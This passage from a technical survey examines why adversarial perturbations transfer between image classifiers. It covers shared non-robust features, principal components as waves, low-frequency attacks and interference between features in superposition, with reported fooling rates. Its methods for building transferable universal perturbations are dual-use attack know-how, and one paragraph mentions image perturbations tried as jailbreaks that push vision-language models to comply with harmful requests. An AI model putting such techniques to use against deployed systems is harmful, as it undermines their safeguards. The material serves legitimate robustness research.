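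Size alone isn't sufficient. At the same limit, PGD perturbations from the standard ResNet-50 fooled the other standard classifiers on only 6.2% of images. This may be partly because PGD takes many steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that the surrogate's and target's gradients may drift further apart after the first few. According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), the cosine between these gradients tracks transfer closely, but success also depends on the length of the target's gradient, so the cosine is only a relative measure.

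The cosine between two whole images can also miss a texture they share. Two identical patterns of wavy stripes have a cosine of 0 if one is shifted sideways by a quarter of its period, although both would trigger the same edge detectors in a convolutional network. A perturbation with the right texture could therefore disrupt the target model's early layers even if it is misaligned. This would fit the results of Shi and colleagues, in which small patches matched across models but whole images did not.

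Unlike a single direction, a subspace can capture such a texture at any shift, because mixing a wave with a copy shifted by a quarter of its wavelength produces every other shift. But low-frequency waves already provide such a subspace without a surrogate. None of these comparisons measures both the principal angles between two standard classifiers' components across many images and each model's overlap with low-frequency waves, so they don't show how much the models share beyond smooth texture.

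## Tests of why models would share directions

Separately trained networks start from different random weights, so any direction they share must come from something their training has in common. Researchers have looked for this common source in the labels, the statistics of photographs, the design of networks and the way networks compress what they learn.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

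The best-known explanation is that networks learn the same useful patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called "non-robust". It helps a network classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse it.

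Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so if a faint texture predicts the label as well as a visible tail does, training favours neither. Two networks trained on similar data would then learn many of the same faint textures, and a perturbation that reverses those textures to fool one network would also fool the other.

To test whether perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a new class and perturbed the image until a standard network assigned it that class. For example, a dog perturbed towards "cat" was labelled "cat". When the new classes were random, networks trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When every original class had one fixed replacement, they classified 43.7% correctly.

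In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objects that a perturbation can also add faint traces of robust features. When the replacement classes are random, these traces account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The version with fixed replacements is more convincing because its visible content always points to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues then linked these patterns to transfer. They trained five architectures on images perturbed with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture trained this way did on ordinary test images, the more often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. This fits the explanation, but five architectures is a small sample, and those most like the ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

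Some perturbations contain no such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked one ResNet18 while using the gradients of ten others to keep their predictions correct. The resulting perturbations made the attacked network predict the target label on 98.6% of images, but a newly trained ResNet18 did so on only 0.8%. With ordinary PGD, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran also repeated the mislabelling experiment. A network trained on the non-transferring perturbations scored only 2.5% on ordinary test images, compared with 23.7% for PGD. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this result fits their trend, since perturbations without learnable patterns also fail to transfer.

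A network can therefore have weaknesses of its own as well as ones it shares with other networks. PCA keeps only directions that recur across images, which might filter out some of the weaknesses specific to one network. Nakkiran computed a separate perturbation for each image, so the experiment didn't measure how many of these PCA would keep.

### Accuracy along the vulnerable directions

If perturbations reverse useful patterns, their principal components should also be useful for classification. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, tested this by computing the singular vectors of a matrix of DeepFool perturbations. They projected images onto the span of the first few vectors and measured how well the network classified the projected images.

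Relatively few leading vectors were enough to recover much of the network's accuracy. When Jetley and colleagues instead added vectors starting with the smallest singular values, accuracy recovered much later. The directions that make the network easy to fool are thus largely the ones it uses to classify. They conclude that a defence can't suppress the network's response to these directions without losing accuracy.

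For example, when they shrank images to 100 by 100 pixels and enlarged them again before an AlexNet classified them, accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. Perturbations computed without this resizing fooled the protected network on only 42% of images, but making them ten times as long raised the rate to 88%. Even then, their norm was only about 1.5% of the average image's.

In an experiment relevant to the problem of the component's sign, Jetley and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 images along directions in which the decision boundary curves. They extracted these directions using the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. One direction was a pattern of faint diamond stripes, and moving either way along it caused images of other classes to be classified as "frog", so an attacker with such a direction could use either sign.

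These results don't separate the effect of predictive features from the effect of smoothness. Most of a photograph's content is smooth variation, so projecting images onto a few smooth patterns would also preserve much of what a network needs. Jetley and colleagues found that perturbations confined to a subspace could be small when the subspace captured a recognisable version of the image. A stricter test would compare the leading singular vectors with an equal number of low-frequency waves.

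### Why PCA can return waves

If radio signals can start at any moment, the components of their perturbations can be sine waves. The following derivation shows why, and it extends to images. Let P be the matrix that shifts a vector's entries by one place and moves the last entry to the front. Suppose shifting all the perturbations this way leaves their second-moment matrix M unchanged. Then PMPᵀ = M, and because P only rearranges entries, PM = MP.

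Now take a wave w of frequency k, with entries

w_j = exp(2πi jk/d),

where d is the number of coordinates and i is the square root of −1. Shifting the wave only multiplies it by a constant, so Pw = cw. It follows that

P(Mw) = M(Pw) = c(Mw).

Shifting Mw therefore multiplies it by the same constant c. Each of the d frequencies has a different c, so only multiples of w are multiplied by this c when shifted. So Mw = λw, and every wave is an eigenvector of M. Its eigenvalue is the average share of the perturbations' squared length at that frequency.

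Suppose a 4×4 matrix has first row (0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.15), and each later row is the one above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 0.6. The wave (1, 0, −1, 0) and its shifted copy (0, 1, 0, −1) both have eigenvalue 0.2. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.

For images, the same argument applies to horizontal and vertical shifts, and the components are two-dimensional waves, each with its own mixture of colours. A wave and its copy shifted by a quarter of a wavelength have equal eigenvalues, so the top eigenvalue can't exceed 0.5 unless it belongs to a uniform tint or a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. The surrogate determines only the ranking of the frequencies and their colours.

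The condition holds only approximately, because photographers tend to centre their subjects and many networks treat the edges of an image differently. Kamath and colleagues found gradient components concentrated in a few regions. A single wave can't be concentrated like this, but components estimated from a small sample can be mixtures of waves with nearly equal eigenvalues, and a mixture can be.

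The derivation implies that PCA can return waves even when no individual perturbation looks like one. If every perturbation contained the outline of an ear at a random position, the components would still be waves, because the ear's shape depends on how its waves line up, and M doesn't preserve that alignment. PCA can therefore discard the patterns that the feature explanation relies on.

### Tests with single waves and frequency bands

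In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) derive wave-shaped directions from the architecture instead of the data. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so if the image wraps around at its edges, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They prove that if the layers in a stack are linear and keep the image's size, the stack is most sensitive to input directions that are single waves. If layers shrink the image, these directions are combinations of a few waves. Real networks are nonlinear, so the proof only suggests what to look for in them.

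They then used one wave as a universal perturbation on four ImageNet classifiers. The table gives fooling rates when each pixel value could change by at most 10 out of 255. In the third row, every entry of the wave is set to +10 or −10, according to its sign.

| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8% | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| One wave | 35% | 39% | 50% | 37% |
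| Signs of one wave | 44% | 40% | 53% | 40% |
| Best universal perturbation from 2016 | 46% | 50% | 65% | 56% |

On average, the signed wave achieved 78% of the optimised perturbations' advantage over random noise. Tsuzuku and Sato picked the best of several optimised perturbations for each network but used the same wave for all four, which favours the optimised perturbations. However, they chose the wave's frequency by measuring fooling rates on these architectures. An attacker would have to send queries or use a surrogate to choose the frequency, but would need only predicted labels and would search over two whole numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values.

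In the same experiments, multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions, mostly lacked the sensitivity to particular waves that convolutional networks showed on the same datasets. The statistics of the photographs alone therefore can't explain that sensitivity. Convolutions alone can't explain it either, because on MNIST a wave fooled three of four convolutional networks on fewer than 1% of images.

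In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested whether low frequencies help because they are smooth or just because they leave fewer directions to search. They ran a version of PGD on 299 by 299 images, keeping the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. Low frequencies always worked best, so the number of directions doesn't explain their advantage.

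The next table compares unrestricted perturbations with ones confined to the lowest 18% of frequencies. Each attack used three surrogates and ten steps, with a limit of 16 out of 255.

| Surrogates | Target | Unrestricted | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 70% | 65% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 18% | 46% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 19% | 62% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 13% | 60% |

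When attacks were transferred between ordinary networks, discarding 82% of the frequencies lowered the success rate by only 5 percentage points, so low frequencies were enough for most of the effect. Because the restriction didn't improve the attacks, Sharma and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks also share weaknesses at higher frequencies. Adversarial training seems to remove many of those weaknesses but leave the low-frequency ones.

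This doesn't show that an attacker can do without a surrogate, because both kinds of perturbation followed surrogate gradients. The restriction fixed only which frequencies could be used, and the gradients determined how to combine them. The benefit depends on image size. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* reports that on CIFAR-10, where images are small, keeping a quarter of the frequencies lowered transfer between adversarially trained networks from 38% to 29%.

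### Interference between features

A third explanation concerns the network's internal representations. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a concept that a network represents as a direction in a layer's activations. When a layer has more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and the partial activation of other features interference.

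*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as they packed more features into each dimension. The paper suggests that superposition might also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, but leaves open how much it matters in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. For a ResNet18 they report only the second effect, which doesn't establish that superposition causes its vulnerability.

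*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied a task whose correct answer is known after any perturbation. Each input lists the amount of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers, fewer than k, and computes a score for each class from them.

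An example with three classes and two dimensions shows how this fails. Suppose the network represents classes A, B and C as unit vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and scores each class by projecting the compressed input onto its vector. With evidence of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and none for C, the scores are 1.64, 1.61 and 0.64, so the network correctly chooses A. Adding 0.1 of evidence for C leaves A's score unchanged but raises B's to 1.68. The network now chooses B, although A still has the most evidence and B's evidence hasn't changed.

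In general, the best perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W is the compression matrix and w_j and w_k are the class vectors. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

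The formula also implies that every such perturbation lies in a space of at most m dimensions, which PCA would recover. But, as Stevinson and colleagues note, PCA doesn't show how the features are arranged inside that space. An attacker needs to know the arrangement to choose a fixed perturbation, but may not need it if they can query the target.

They tested transfer by changing which inputs tend to be active together. Across 45 pairs of networks with different random seeds, transfer was 5% for uncorrelated inputs, 33% when classes were active in pairs, and 98% when neighbouring classes around a ring tended to be active together. Stronger correlations left fewer ways to arrange features, so separately trained networks were more alike. The 5% result also challenges the feature explanation, because those networks learned the same task from the same useful inputs and still had different weaknesses.

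However, an attacker might not need a surrogate even in the 98% case. Moving every class one place around the ring leaves the input statistics unchanged, as in the derivation for images. If the seven class vectors are evenly spaced in a regular order, every optimal perturbation combines a sine and a cosine of one frequency around the ring, and only three frequencies are possible.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer before the class scores. They used pixel gradients to measure how much each attack pushed towards each class, leaving out the original class and the attack's target class, and compared this with the push predicted from the angles between class vectors. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. In models without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay, which penalises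 large weights, reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

Part of this correlation is expected because each score is a projection onto a class vector. Any perturbation that moves the narrow layer's activations towards the target class will therefore affect the other classes roughly as predicted, especially in only two dimensions. The angles between class vectors are better evidence of a shared arrangement, because they correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across random seeds. But a perturbation of pixels also passes through all the earlier layers, and the transfer rates come only from the synthetic task. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

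### Perturbing inputs and perturbing representations

The components in all these attacks are patterns of pixels. An attacker could instead run PCA on perturbations of a hidden layer's activations, but *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the resulting directions to fail on other models.

Their example is a kernel regression, which computes an internal representation φ(x) of each input and then a weighted sum of its entries, f(x) = w · φ(x). A second model uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel in the weighted sum, so both models give the same output for every input, and any perturbation of the input has the same effect on both.

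Adding a vector δ to the representation changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best perturbation for the first model is as likely to move the second model's output in the wrong direction as in the right one. The average size of its effect on the second model is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, or 3.5% for 512 dimensions.

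Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seeds. They optimised universal perturbations to turn CIFAR-10 images of one class into another specific class. Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on new networks as on those used to optimise them. Perturbations of hidden layers did far worse on new networks, although those in the first layer occasionally transferred.

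Perturbations can transfer between models whose representations are similar. In language models, perturbations of the internal vectors that represent a prompt transferred consistently between 13 versions fine-tuned from one Llama model. The average cosine similarity between these versions' representations was above 0.9. For independently developed models it was below 0.05, and such perturbations mostly failed to transfer between them.

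This explains why a component must be in pixel coordinates before an attacker adds it to another model's input. Singular vectors of hidden-layer Jacobians qualify, because the Jacobian maps changes in the layer back to changes in pixels. The argument explains less about why pixel directions transfer in practice, since two models with identical outputs would also have identical gradients, but the gradients of real classifiers are often nearly perpendicular.

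Stevinson and colleagues' result about rotated features has the same limitation. They prove that two networks share their best perturbations if the same rotation maps one network's compression matrix and class vectors to the other's. But the rotation cancels in the scores, so the two networks also compute the same function.

Vision-language models are a harder case. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies in which image perturbations failed to make other models comply with harmful requests. They suggest that images act like internal perturbations in these models because each model has its own adapter between the image encoder and the language model. But an image is an input by the usual definition, so shared pixel coordinates alone don't guarantee transfer.

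### Where the predictions differ

The first three explanations lead to different expectations about the components.

| Explanation | Expected components | When transfer should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Shared predictive features | Patterns that carry information about the label | When models learn different labels |
| Image statistics and architecture | Mostly waves, whatever the labels | When models are sensitive to different frequencies |
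| Interference | About as many strong directions as the representation has effective dimensions | When models arrange the same features differently |

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, test the first two most directly. They repeated the mislabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. Networks trained on perturbations made for individual images reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary images, while those trained on universal perturbations reached 23.2%. Accuracy fell as more images shared each perturbation, to 34.3% for 16 images and 19.1% for 256.

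Universal perturbations also transferred less well, both to another ResNet-18 and to a VGG16. They still had some effect after wrap-around shifts, whereas perturbations for individual images fell to chance level when shifted by more than eight pixels. Directions that work on many inputs seem to contain less predictive information and depend less on position, as would be expected of principal components if the second explanation is right. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the test itself, because a network trained repeatedly on the same few perturbations can memorise them instead of learning anything that also occurs in ordinary images.

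However, the universal perturbations contained recognisable bird and dog heads, so they weren't plain waves. The patches that looked most like the target class were the most effective. Park and colleagues optimised each perturbation for one target class, while PCA on untargeted perturbations mixes many classes, so its components might contain fewer such shapes.

Networks trained on random labels have similar patch components, which is also evidence that predictive features are not the whole explanation. In QEBA, principal components and smooth patterns performed almost equally well, which fits the wave explanation. Neither result tests interference, because nobody appears to have varied a network's effective dimensions and then compared its perturbation components with another network's.

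The greater similarity between adversarially trained models may be due to shared robust features, or to their remaining weaknesses being mostly low-frequency, as the experiments of Sharma and colleagues suggest. Comparing the models' components after removing the low frequencies would help to distinguish these explanations.
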